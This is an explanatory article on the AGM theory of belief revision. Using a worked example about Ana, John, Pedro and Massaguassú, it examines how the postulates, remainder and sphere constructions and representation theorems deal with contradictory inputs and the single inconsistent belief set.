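# Inconsistent Beliefs and Inputs in AGM Belief Revision

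## What does the AGM theory of belief revision say?

Belief revision, a branch of logic and formal epistemology, studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson introduced the field's standard theory, called AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, and learning as a function that takes this set and a new sentence and returns another set. A short list of postulates restricts what the function may return. They are meant to make the agent accept the new sentence and stay consistent while giving up no more than it has to. Problems arise when the new sentence contradicts itself, which makes consistency impossible, or when the agent's beliefs were already inconsistent. The postulates still determine a result in these cases, but logicians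 disagree about whether it is acceptable.

The ideas behind AGM theory came from both philosophy and computer science. Isaac Levi, a philosopher, posed many of the field's problems in the 1970s and supplied much of its formal framework. Computer scientists were also writing procedures for updating databases, where a new entry can clash with old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), revised in July 2026, traces this work through Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 and a 1983 paper on database priorities by Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi.

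The third source was law, as Carnota and Rodríguez (2006) describe in some detail in *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial*. Alchourrón wanted to know what happens to a legal code when a legislature repeals one norm. If the repealed norm also follows from other norms in the code, something else must be removed too, and there are often several candidates. Makinson first thought that logic had nothing to offer here, since it cannot choose between the candidates. He and Alchourrón came to think that logic can still provide principles that every acceptable outcome should satisfy. Gärdenfors had been writing principles of this kind for changes of belief, in search of a foundation for the logic of conditional sentences. He also edited the journal to which Alchourrón and Makinson sent their next paper.

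### Belief sets and three ways of changing them

A small example, simplified from one that Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, adapt from a textbook, will do for the whole theory. Ana knows that Pedro comes from a place called Massaguassú, but has no idea where it is. Three sentences matter to her:

- j: John comes from Portugal.
- c: John and Pedro come from the same country.
- m: Massaguassú is in Portugal.

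Any two of these imply the third. That leaves five possible situations:

| Situation | j | c | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | false | true |
| 5 | false | false | false |

Cn(A) is the set of all sentences that follow from the set A. AGM places only a few conditions on Cn. Cn(A) must include every sentence in A, adding premises must never remove a consequence, and applying Cn a second time must add nothing. Cn must also cover everything that classical truth-functional logic can derive. It may cover more, which is why Ana's logic can include the link between j, c and m. A belief set is a set K with K = Cn(K), so it contains everything that follows from it.

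Nobody actually believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Levi answered that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing. If Ana believes j and c, she is committed to m even if she has never put the two together.

Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Suppose Ana starts with Cn({j}), which leaves situations 1 and 2 open. Someone tells her that John and Pedro are compatriots (c). After she expands by c, only situation 1 remains, and she believes that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Call this larger belief set K.

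Contraction, K ÷ p, removes a sentence. If Ana comes to doubt that Massaguassú is in Portugal, deleting m alone is not enough, because j and c together imply it. She must also give up j or c or both. Revision, K * p, adds a sentence and removes others where consistency requires it. If Ana sees on a map that Massaguassú is in Brazil, she must accept ¬m (the negation of m) and give up m, along with j or c or both.

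Logic alone determines the result of expansion, but not the results of the other two operations. For example, logic does not determine whether Ana should trust what she heard about John's origins or what she heard about the two being compatriots.

### The postulates for revision

Logic alone does not determine the outcome of a revision, so AGM restricts it with eight postulates. The first six below are basic, and the last two are supplementary.

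| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Revision never yields more than expansion would. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new sentence fits the old beliefs, revision is plain expansion. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, then K * p is consistent | A consistent input leads to consistent beliefs. |
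| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K * p = K * q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q fits the beliefs revised by p, learning both together yields all of that too. |

Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, read the eight postulates as three principles in order of priority: success, consistency and minimal change. This order reflects the assumption that the new information is beyond doubt while the old beliefs may be wrong. Success is the most controversial postulate, and several theories that depart from AGM drop it.

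The six basic postulates do less to enforce minimal change than they seem to. Inclusion and vacuity constrain the revision only when p is compatible with K. When Ana learns ¬m, which conflicts with what she believes, the basic postulates require only that her new belief set be consistent, contain ¬m, and stay the same if ¬m is replaced by a logically equivalent sentence. They let her keep j, keep c, or drop both.

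The supplementary postulates, superexpansion and subexpansion, constrain how Ana's responses to different inputs relate to one another. Suppose that on learning ¬m she keeps j and gives up c. She then also believes "j or c", because j implies it. Now suppose the input had been ¬m together with "j or c". The addition should make no difference, since she would have believed it anyway, and the two postulates together guarantee this. Under the basic six alone, she could respond to the longer input by giving up j and keeping c.

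### Partial meet contraction and the Levi identity

The postulates describe good revisions but don't give a way to construct one. The construction in the 1985 paper starts from contraction. The first step in contracting K by p is to find the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. A subset is "largest" if adding any other sentence of K would make it imply p. Logicians call these subsets remainders and write rem(K, p) for the set of them.

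For Ana, rem(K, m) has three members, and the table of situations shows why. Her beliefs leave only situation 1 open. To stop believing m she has to reopen at least one situation in which m is false, and a remainder reopens exactly one. The candidates are situations 2, 3 and 5:

- Reopening situation 2 gives Cn({j}). Ana keeps her belief about John and loses c.
- Reopening situation 3 gives Cn({c}). She keeps the belief that the two are compatriots and loses j.
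- Reopening situation 5 leaves her believing only that j, c and m are either all true or all false, together with what follows from that.

A selection function γ picks the remainders most worth keeping, always at least one, and the contraction is their intersection: K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(rem(K, p)). If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders, and contraction leaves K unchanged.

Alchourrón and Makinson had tried the two extreme choices in 1982, and both went wrong. Full meet contraction keeps only what all the remainders share. Maxichoice contraction always picks a single remainder. To see the damage each one does, one needs the step from contraction to revision, which is the Levi identity: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first removes whatever implies the negation of the new sentence, and then adds the new sentence, which can no longer cause a conflict. For Ana this means contracting by m and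 expanding by ¬m. The outcome depends on what γ selected:

| Remainders selected | K ÷ m | K * ¬m |
|---|---|---|
| Cn({j}) only | Cn({j}) | Cn({j, ¬m}), so not c |
| Cn({j}) and Cn({c}) | Cn({j ∨ c}) | Cn({j ∨ c, ¬m}), so exactly one of j and c |
| All three (full meet) | Cn({m → j}) | Cn({¬m}) |

In the last row, Ana believes only the new sentence and its consequences, so she has lost her views about John and Pedro. Full meet revision has this result whenever an input conflicts with the old beliefs.

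Maxichoice has the opposite problem. Before Ana heard that the two men are compatriots, she believed j and had no view on c. Suppose she had been told then that j is false. Maxichoice would have reopened a single situation, say 3, and once she added ¬j, only situation 3 would have been left. She would then have believed, without evidence, that John and Pedro come from the same country. In general, as Carnota and Rodríguez explain, maxichoice revision gives the agent an opinion on everything. Partial meet contraction can select some of the remainders and leave out others, so it is not forced into either result.

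Contraction has six basic postulates. Five are similar to those in the first table: the result is a belief set; it does not contain p unless p is a logical truth; it is a subset of K; it equals K if K did not contain p; and contracting by equivalent sentences gives the same result. The sixth is recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which means that removing a sentence and then adding it back restores every original belief. In Ana's case, the only situations that contracting by m makes possible again are ones in which m is false, so adding m back rules them all out.

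Recovery has drawn more criticism than any other postulate in the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later confirms that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must then believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. The objection seems right to many people, but finding a plausible contraction operation for belief sets that does not satisfy recovery is still an open problem.

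One can also define contraction from revision, using the Harper identity K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * ¬p). Gärdenfors had treated revision as the basic operation, while Alchourrón and Makinson preferred contraction. Makinson later recalled that they settled the matter "more or less by a vote of two to one".

### Spheres and plausibility orderings

The five situations in Ana's table are simple examples of what logicians call possible worlds. A possible world is a maximal consistent set of sentences, meaning a consistent set that, for each sentence of the language, contains either that sentence or its negation. [K] is the set of worlds in which everything in K is true, and [p] is the set of worlds in which p is true. K and [K] are two ways of describing the same beliefs. The more an agent believes, the fewer worlds [K] contains.

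Adam Grove used this picture in 1988 to give AGM a geometry. Surround [K] with a nested series of larger and larger sets of worlds, the spheres, where a sphere further out contains worlds that are further from what the agent believes. Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, list the exact conditions:

1. Of any two spheres, one contains the other.
2. The innermost sphere is [K].
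3. The outermost sphere is the set of all worlds.
4. If any sphere overlaps [p], there is a smallest sphere that does.

Revision by a consistent sentence p starts at [K] and moves outward to the first sphere that overlaps [p]. The new beliefs are the sentences true in every world of that overlap. The fourth condition is needed for infinite languages, where there might otherwise be ever closer p-worlds and no closest ones.

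Suppose Ana trusts her information about John more than the remark that the men are compatriots. Her spheres could be {1}, then {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3, 5}, then all five situations. When she learns ¬m, the smallest sphere containing a ¬m-world is {1, 2}, and its only ¬m-world is 2. She ends up believing that John is Portuguese and that Pedro is not his compatriot, which matches the first row of the selection table. If she learns ¬j instead, the smallest sphere containing a ¬j-world is {1, 2, 3, 5}, and its ¬j-worlds are 3 and 5. She then believes that neither John nor Massaguassú is Portuguese and has no opinion on whether the two men share a country.

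The same ordering determines which sentences are hard to give up. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed ranking sentences directly by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful a sentence is in inquiry and deliberation. A belief q survives contraction by p exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p, or when p is a logical truth. A sentence is more entrenched the further out one must go to find a world where it is false. In Ana's case, the nearest worlds where m is false are in the second sphere, but the nearest where "m or j" is false are in the third, so j survives contraction by m. She gives up c because "m or c" is already false at some world in the second sphere.

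Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, two computer scientists, gave the version that most later work uses. They assumed a propositional language with finitely many basic sentences, in which a single sentence can express any set of beliefs. Closure then drops out as a separate requirement, inclusion and vacuity merge, and eight postulates become six. In place of spheres they used an assignment, which gives each K a plausibility ordering of the worlds, written ≤K. The ordering has to be total and transitive: it ranks any two worlds, ties allowed, and it never runs in a circle. In the formulation of Falakh and colleagues, the assignment is faithful if three things hold:

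- No world in [K] is strictly more plausible than another world in [K].
- Every world in [K] is strictly more plausible than every world outside it.
- Logically equivalent K receive the same ordering.

Revision by p selects the most plausible p-worlds: [K * p] = min([p], ≤K). Spheres and orderings carry the same information here, since two worlds are equally plausible exactly when they lie in the same ring.

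### What the representation theorems establish

AGM has several representation theorems, each showing that a list of postulates and a construction define exactly the same operations. An operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic contraction postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction, and it satisfies the six basic revision postulates if and only if the Levi identity yields it from a partial meet contraction. Alchourrón and colleagues also proved that a revision satisfies all eight postulates if and only if it can be built from a selection function that always chooses the best remainders by a single transitive ranking. Grove showed that sphere-based revision gives the same class. Entrenchment-based revision also gives this class, and Katsuno and Mendelzon proved the matching result for faithful assignments. *Belief Revision Theory*, a formalisation in higher-order logic,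 contains computer-checked proofs of all the theorems in the 1985 paper.

One direction of the argument is short. Suppose an agent revises by choosing the most plausible worlds, and some of the most plausible p-worlds are also q-worlds. Then those are exactly the most plausible worlds where p and q both hold, because any other world where both hold is a p-world that is less plausible than the most plausible p-worlds. So K * (p ∧ q) equals (K * p) + q, as the two supplementary postulates require in this case.

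Conversely, the ordering can be recovered from any operation that satisfies the postulates. In a finite language, each world has a sentence true only in that world. Two worlds outside [K] can be compared by revising K by the disjunction of their sentences and checking which of them are compatible with the result. The supplementary postulates guarantee that these comparisons form a single ranking.

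So anyone who accepts all eight postulates must revise as if by a plausibility ordering. The theorems do not show that the postulates are right, and they give little guidance on which ordering a sensible agent would have. An ordering that ranks all worlds outside [K] as equally plausible is allowed, and it produces full meet revision, the operation that wiped out Ana's views on John and Pedro. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) points out that this operation satisfies all eight postulates, and the philosopher Hans Rott calls it amnesic. Anything that keeps an agent's memory intact must come from the ordering, which the postulates leave to the agent.

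The results also depend on the logic. Falakh and colleagues show that Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem fails once the language has infinitely many basic sentences, because there may be no most plausible p-world, or no sentence that describes the selected worlds. In some weak logics, such as the Horn fragment of propositional logic, the ordering behind an AGM revision can contain a cycle. Falakh and colleagues prove a general theorem with a weaker condition in place of transitivity, and find that transitive orderings always suffice if the logic can express "or". Peppas and Williams extended the ordering of models to first-order logic, where two different models can make exactly the same sentences true.

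Modern statements of the theorem often leave out agents whose starting beliefs are inconsistent. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), for example, states it only for agents with consistent starting beliefs, on the grounds that this loses no generality.

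## What happens when an AGM agent meets a contradiction?

Representation theorems can be restricted to agents who start out consistent, but AGM itself also allows inconsistent ones, and a consistent agent can become inconsistent in a single step. Whether she does depends on the kind of contradiction she meets. "Inconsistent information" can mean at least five things, and AGM handles them differently. In the table, K is Ana's belief set when only situation 1 is open, so she believes j, c and m.

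| What happens | Ana's version | What AGM returns |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent input conflicts with K | She sees on a map that ¬m | Consistent beliefs that include ¬m |
| Consistent inputs conflict with one another over time | The map shows ¬m, and a newer atlas later shows m | Consistent beliefs after each input, with few links between the two steps |
| Several inputs arrive together and cannot all be true | A letter states j, c and ¬m | Nothing, until someone turns the letter into single sentences |
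| One input contradicts itself | A letter states j ∧ ¬j | Belief in every sentence |
| The starting beliefs are already inconsistent | She believes everything and then sees the map | Consistent beliefs that need have nothing to do with what she once believed |

The map on its own is the kind of case that AGM's founders had in mind, and Ana's plausibility ordering settles it.

AGM treats the map and the atlas as two separate revisions, and both results are consistent because both inputs are. If the second input had been compatible with what Ana believed after the first, the two revisions would have given the same result as a single revision by both inputs together. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, derive from the eight postulates that if ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) * q = K * (p ∧ q). But the atlas contradicts the map, and in that case the postulates hardly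 restrict the outcome. Ana must believe m again, which leaves situations 1 and 4. She may return to situation 1, where she began, or end up in situation 4, believing that John is not from Portugal and that the two men come from different countries. *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* describes repeated revision as a topic that AGM largely leaves open.

AGM at least guarantees consistency here, unlike the "irrevocable" operation that the logician Krister Segerberg proposed. His operation handles each new input by revising the original beliefs by the conjunction of everything learned since. Becher (1999), in *Funciones binarias para el cambio de teorías*, points out that once two inputs conflict, their conjunction is a contradiction, so the agent believes everything and no later input can restore consistency.

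The letter that states j, c and ¬m is not an AGM input, since the revision function takes one sentence at a time. If Ana revises by its sentences one by one, she stays consistent, but the result depends on the order. She will believe whichever sentence came last and must lack at least one of the other two. If she joins them into the single sentence j ∧ c ∧ ¬m, the input is a contradiction, because her logic includes the link between j, c and m. AGM has no rule for choosing between these two ways of handling a jointly inconsistent set.

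### Explosion, and why there is only one inconsistent belief set

Explosion is the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. If a set of sentences implies both m and ¬m, then it also implies any sentence q, such as "the moon is made of glass".

1. From m, infer "m or q". If m is true, then at least one of m and q is true.
2. From "m or q" together with ¬m, infer q. At least one of the two is true, and it isn't m.

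The argument works for any sentence q, so the set implies every sentence. Possible worlds give the same result more quickly. A sentence follows from a set if it is true in every world where the whole set is true. No world makes both m and ¬m true, so no world can be a counterexample. AGM requires Cn to include everything that classical truth-functional logic can derive, so this result applies to every AGM agent.

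A belief set that contains a sentence and its negation implies every sentence, by explosion. Because a belief set contains whatever it implies, any inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so there is only one. Gärdenfors (1992) draws this conclusion in *Belief Revision* and calls the set K⊥, the absurd belief set.

Someone with one contradictory belief about a Brazilian village, someone with one about arithmetic, and someone whose every belief is contradictory all have the same belief set, K⊥. It doesn't record where the inconsistency began or which beliefs were sound. In terms of worlds, [K⊥] is the empty set.

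### Accepting a contradiction

⊥ stands for any sentence that implies everything, such as j ∧ ¬j. All such sentences are logically equivalent, so by extensionality revising by any of them gives the same result. What is K * ⊥?

The success and closure postulates imply that K * ⊥ = K⊥, the set of all sentences, for any belief set K. By success, ⊥ ∈ K * ⊥. By closure, K * ⊥ contains everything that follows from its members, and everything follows from ⊥.

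The other basic postulates do not conflict with this. Consistency applies only to consistent inputs. Inclusion requires K * ⊥ to be a subset of K + ⊥, which is K⊥. Vacuity applies only if K lacks ¬⊥, and no belief set does, because ¬⊥ is a logical truth.

The Levi identity gives the same result and makes the reason clearer. Revision by ⊥ is contraction by ¬⊥ followed by expansion by ⊥. Since ¬⊥ is a logical truth, which even the empty set implies, there are no remainders, and the contraction leaves K unchanged. Expansion then gives K + ⊥ = Cn(K ∪ {⊥}) = K⊥. When a consistent input conflicts with Ana's beliefs, she can accept it and stay consistent by giving up some of them. A contradiction is inconsistent on its own, so she could not accept it consistently even if she gave up every belief she has.

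In Gärdenfors's version of the consistency postulate, K * p = K⊥ if and only if p is a contradiction. The "if" direction follows from closure and success, as above. The "only if" direction is the protection AGM offers, since no consistent input can lead an agent to K⊥.

An AGM agent can accept a contradiction, but only by believing everything. The revision function has a value for every sentence, and the success postulate guarantees that the agent accepts the input. Any AGM belief set that contains j ∧ ¬j also contains "the moon is made of glass".

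Expansion does not guarantee a consistent result. If Ana simply adds ¬m to K, the result is K⊥, even though ¬m is consistent. The Levi identity therefore contracts first and then expands. In the reverse order, Ana would have to contract from K⊥, where all distinctions are lost, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Getting out again

Suppose Ana has accepted a contradiction, so her belief set is K⊥, and she now sees the map. The consistency postulate requires K⊥ * ¬m to be consistent, so she must give up K⊥, but the postulate doesn't determine which consistent belief set replaces it.

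For an agent with consistent beliefs, inclusion and vacuity are the postulates that connect the new beliefs to the old ones. Neither constrains the revision of K⊥. Inclusion requires K⊥ * p ⊆ K⊥ + p, but K⊥ + p is K⊥, which contains every belief set. Vacuity applies when ¬p ∉ K⊥, which never happens. The remaining basic postulates require only that the result be a consistent belief set containing p and that equivalent inputs give the same result.

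The construction by remainders leads to the same conclusion. Under the Levi identity, revising K⊥ by a consistent sentence p begins by contracting K⊥ by ¬p, so the remainders are the maximal sets of sentences that do not imply ¬p.

- X is consistent, because an inconsistent set would imply ¬p.
- X contains p. If adding p to X made it imply ¬p, then X would already imply "if p, then ¬p", which is equivalent to ¬p. So adding p does no harm, and a largest set leaves out nothing that it could harmlessly include.
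- X contains q or ¬q for every sentence q. If it contained neither, then adding either one would make it imply ¬p. But then X would imply ¬p on its own, since one of q and ¬q has to be true.

So X is a complete and consistent theory that contains p, that is, a possible world in which p is true. Conversely, every such world is a remainder, because it does not imply ¬p and any new sentence added to it would contradict one already in it.

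In the map example, the remainders of K⊥ by m are the complete theories of situations 2, 3 and 5. When Ana contracted her consistent belief set K by m, each remainder left situation 1 open and reopened one of these three. The remainders of K⊥ don't leave situation 1 open, because K⊥ has no open situations to keep.

The result then depends on the selection function. Full meet contraction keeps what all the p-worlds have in common, so full meet revision gives Cn({p}), as it does whenever p conflicts with the agent's beliefs. Maxichoice contraction picks a single p-world, so Ana goes from believing everything to having a consistent but quite arbitrary opinion on every question. Partial meet contraction can give either result or something in between.

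For a single conflicting input, starting from K⊥ is not much worse than starting from consistent beliefs. When Ana has consistent beliefs and learns ¬m, the postulates also let her end up with any of the ¬m-situations, or any combination of them. The difference lies in the inputs that do not conflict with consistent beliefs. There are five situations, so up to equivalence there are 31 consistent sentences about j, c and m, one for each non-empty set of situations. Sixteen of these are true in situation 1, and if Ana believes K and learns one of them, inclusion and vacuity force her to keep K exactly as it is. If she believes K⊥, inclusion and vacuity settle none of the 31 cases, because every consistent input conflicts with K⊥.

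Revising a consistent belief set K by a tautology ⊤ changes nothing, so K * ⊤ = K. But revising the inconsistent belief set K⊥ by ⊤ must produce a consistent set, because ⊤ is consistent. An agent who believes everything and then hears that it is either raining or not raining therefore has to give up a vast number of beliefs, even though the input has no content.

Contraction has a similar problem. Suppose Ana believes everything and only wants to stop believing m. Recovery requires that expanding K⊥ ÷ m by m give back all of K⊥, which is possible only if K⊥ ÷ m contains ¬m. So she cannot suspend judgement about m, because giving it up leaves her believing that it is false.

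Revising K⊥ cannot always preserve what revising smaller belief sets would preserve, even though K⊥ contains all of them. Freund and Lehmann use K⊥ to show that the postulates contradict the principle that if K ⊆ K′, then K * p ⊆ K′ * p. For any consistent sentence r, revising Cn({r}) by ⊤ leaves it unchanged, so r is in Cn({r}) * ⊤. Since Cn({r}) is part of K⊥, the principle would put r in K⊥ * ⊤ as well. But m and ¬m are both consistent sentences, so K⊥ * ⊤ would contain both and be inconsistent, which the consistency postulate forbids.

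### Spheres without a centre

Plausibility orderings were meant to provide the guidance that the postulates lack. They can also provide it for the inconsistent belief set K⊥, but nothing ensures that this guidance reflects Ana's own judgments of plausibility.

In Grove's system the innermost sphere is [K], so for K⊥ it is the empty set. The remaining conditions do not determine the outer spheres. One admissible arrangement is Ana's old spheres with an empty one inside: ∅, {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3, 5}, then all five situations. The empty sphere overlaps nothing, so revision never stops there, and with this arrangement Ana responds to every consistent input exactly as she would have before she accepted the contradiction. Even revising by a tautology returns her to K.

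Another admissible arrangement is ∅, {4}, then all five situations. With it, revising by a tautology leaves Ana believing that Massaguassú is in Portugal, that John isn't from there and that Pedro isn't his compatriot. Both arrangements satisfy all eight postulates. So an AGM agent can repair a contradiction, but only if K⊥ already has the right spheres, and spheres that suit Ana would be wrong for nearly everyone else.

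The faithful assignments of Katsuno and Mendelzon have the same weakness. Two of the three conditions require the worlds in [K] to be equally plausible and more plausible than all others, so any ordering satisfies them when [K] is empty. The third condition makes the problem worse by requiring logically equivalent beliefs to receive the same ordering. Since all contradictions are equivalent, every inconsistent starting point gets the same ordering.

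In *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP*, Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022) describe an agent who believes p ∧ ¬p ∧ q ∧ r, perhaps because she collected her beliefs from many sources, and who then learns ¬q. Her revised beliefs must be consistent, so learning ¬q also resolves the conflict over p, even though p and q may be unrelated. She may also lose r, because her starting beliefs are equivalent to p ∧ ¬p ∧ q ∧ ¬r, and a faithful assignment must treat equivalent beliefs the same way.

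The gap is clearest in epistemic entrenchment, because Gärdenfors had to write an exception into the definition. His minimality condition begins "When K ≠ K⊥" and requires a sentence to be outside K exactly when it is at the bottom of the entrenchment ordering. This condition connects the ordering to the agent's beliefs by making them the sentences that rank above the bottom.

Minimality needs the exception for K⊥ because another condition requires a sentence to be at most as entrenched as anything it implies. Since ⊥ implies everything, it is always at the bottom of the ordering. Without the exception, minimality would therefore place ⊥ outside K⊥, which contains every sentence. With the exception, as Becher notes, minimality is vacuous for K⊥. None of the other conditions mentions K, so any entrenchment ordering, whatever the agent's beliefs, is also a legitimate ordering for K⊥.

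### One belief set or all of them

Whether Ana can keep her old spheres when she moves to K⊥ depends on how her way of revising K relates to her way of revising K⊥. AGM can be read in two ways on this point. On the local reading, a revision operation applies to one fixed belief set, taking a sentence and returning a belief set. On the global reading, the operation takes any belief set together with a sentence.

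The notation K * p looks global, and Gärdenfors introduces it that way. He assumes a unique result for every belief set and sentence, and admits that this is a strong assumption. Becher argues that AGM functions are really local, because each selection function, system of spheres or entrenchment ordering belongs to a particular K. One can collect such operations into a family with one for each belief set, but the postulates don't constrain how these operations relate to one another. Freund and Lehmann cite as evidence that wherever the revision symbol occurs more than once in a postulate, the belief set to its left is the same each time.

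If Ana's operation is local to K, it takes her to K⊥, the inconsistent belief set, when she accepts a contradiction. The operation is undefined for K⊥, so she needs a second one to revise her beliefs again, and AGM does not determine where she gets it.

Suppose Ana and Bruno use the same global operation but start with quite different beliefs, K and K′, and each accepts a contradiction, not necessarily the same one. Because the operation is global, both can continue revising, but how they continue cannot depend on the beliefs they started with.

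1. K * ⊥ = K⊥ and K′ * ⊥ = K⊥, so they now have the same belief set.
2. Both see the map. A function gives the same value for the same arguments, so both now believe K⊥ * ¬m.
3. They still have the same belief set, so the same goes for the next input, and for every input after that.

All revision histories that reach K⊥ therefore lead to the same belief sets when followed by the same inputs. The argument needs no assumption except that revision depends only on the current belief set and the input.

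Becher calls this property functionality. It applies to every belief set, so any two agents who reach the same beliefs by different routes will respond alike to any later input. Daniel Lehmann had listed it in 1995 as a "non-postulate" because he thought interesting systems should not make this simplification.

Revising by a contradiction takes every AGM agent to the same belief set, K⊥, which contains every sentence. In a finite language, a complete description of one possible world also gives everyone who accepts it the same beliefs, but it settles every question they had beliefs about. The loss is worse with a contradiction, which erases the agents' differences without settling any of those questions.

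Freund and Lehmann used this loss to prove that no global AGM operation satisfies a postulate proposed in 1994 by the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. The postulate says that if a second input contradicts the first, the first should make no difference, so if q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Let p be ⊥ and q be ⊤. Since ⊤ implies ¬⊥, the postulate requires (K * ⊥) * ⊤ = K * ⊤. If K is consistent, the right side is K. On the left, K * ⊥ is K⊥, so the result is K⊥ * ⊤, which is the same for every K. All consistent belief sets would then have to be identical, which they are not. In the example, Ana would have to return to K and Bruno to K′, but both hold K⊥ after the contradiction, and a function of the belief set alone must give them the same result.

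An agent who reaches K⊥ still has her revision operation, though, and Freund and Lehmann take this to be enough. They interpret the way she revises K⊥ as her default knowledge, her view of what is normally true when p is true. They propose a ninth postulate, under which any two belief sets that conflict with p yield the same result when revised by p. K⊥ conflicts with everything, so the postulate implies that K * p = K⊥ * p whenever K contains ¬p.

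Suppose someone believes that it is raining in both Paris and Orléans, then learns that there are no clouds over Paris. If she assumes by default that Orléans is dry when Paris is cloudless, she concludes that Orléans is dry. She gives no weight to her earlier belief about Orléans, because the new information has discredited the beliefs she held along with it. An agent in K⊥ would conclude the same.

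Under this postulate, the revisions of K⊥ determine those of every other belief set, so K⊥ is no longer a marginal case. Ana could even reverse the steps of the Levi identity, expanding by ¬m and then contracting by m, and get the same result as before. Accepting a contradiction makes no difference to what she believes after the next input if that input would have conflicted with her beliefs anyway. But if the input would have fitted them, she loses a great deal that she would otherwise have kept.

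Freund and Lehmann argue in defence that defaults are more stable than beliefs, much as a physicist's methods usually outlast her theories. That may be true of methods, but Ana has lost information about John, which is not a method. They concede that the AGM framework does not seem to be the right one for studying repeated revision. Theories that let the agent's state record more than her belief set give up the assumption that leads to the loss of history.

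### The exception in recent work

Later authors have changed much in AGM but have mostly kept the exemption for inconsistent inputs. For example, *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) states the consistency postulate only for consistent inputs. It also defines an AGM revision as an operator for a given belief set, which is the local reading.

The proviso also appears in a setting that looks very different from AGM. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, Thielscher and Son (2026) represent the beliefs of several agents, including their beliefs about one another, in a single model that specifies which possible worlds each agent considers possible. An agent's beliefs are inconsistent if she considers no world possible. The model as a whole stays consistent because it always includes a world that represents how things really are.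 So one agent can believe everything while the others' beliefs remain consistent, and expanding one agent's beliefs with something that contradicts them does not change the other agents' beliefs about the facts.

Thielscher and Son need two consistency postulates, both of which apply only if the input is consistent. The first requires the agent who receives the input to end up with consistent beliefs. The second requires every agent whose beliefs were consistent to keep them consistent. An agent who already believes everything must therefore return to consistent beliefs if it receives the input, but need not if only another agent does.

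They also generalise full meet revision. When an input conflicts with what an agent believes, their operator replaces the model with a minimal one, in which no agent believes anything about the facts except tautologies, and then adds the input. If the input is a contradiction, the agent who receives it believes everything, and all the other agents lose all their factual beliefs.

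## Is it a fault that AGM cannot represent contradictory beliefs?

Only one inconsistent belief set is open to an AGM agent, and it contains every sentence. People who call this a fault may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another:

- People have inconsistent beliefs.
- It can be rational to keep them, at least for a while.
- A theory of rational belief change should be able to represent them.

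The claim that people have inconsistent beliefs is the easiest to defend. Tanaka (2005), in *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change*, cites an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis did not believe everything as a result. Da Costa and French (1988), in *Belief and Contradiction*, argue that because people have contradictory beliefs, the most natural logic of belief is a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

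But Lewis's example need not count against AGM if a belief set represents a person's commitments, as Levi held. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, explains that Levi separates a person's commitments from her performance in living up to them. On this view, Lewis was committed to every proposition, but his actual thinking did not live up to that commitment.

This reply is open to Olsson's objection that a theory of commitments matters to actual inquiry only if taking on a commitment helps to bring about the belief. Someone who notices that their three beliefs about street directions are inconsistent doesn't start to believe that the moon is made of glass, even though the inconsistency commits them to it. They drop one of the three beliefs, or wait until they can look at a map.

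### Levi on how careful people end up believing everything

Levi argues that an inconsistent belief set cannot do what a belief set is for. In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991) and earlier books, he treats a belief set K as the agent's standard of serious possibility, so a sentence is seriously possible for her if it is consistent with K. If Ana plans a trip to Massaguassú, she doesn't look up flights to Brazil, because K rules out that Massaguassú is there. K⊥ rules out everything, so it cannot help her choose between plans. It also conflicts with the laws of probability. Levi gives every sentence in a belief set probability 1, but K⊥ contains both m and ¬m, whose probabilities have to add up to 1.

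Levi still thinks a careful person can end up with contradictory beliefs. Tamminga (2003), in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*, explains that Levi's agents expand their beliefs in two ways, only one of which is safe from contradiction.

In deliberate expansion, the agent lists the possible answers to a question, of which exactly one is true according to K. She rejects an answer p if Q(p) < q·M(p), where Q(p) is the probability of p, M(p) is the value of the information she would gain by rejecting p, and q, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures her boldness. Q and M each add up to 1 over the whole list. If she rejected every answer, the probabilities would add up to less than q, and so to less than 1. She therefore always keeps at least one answer that is consistent with K.

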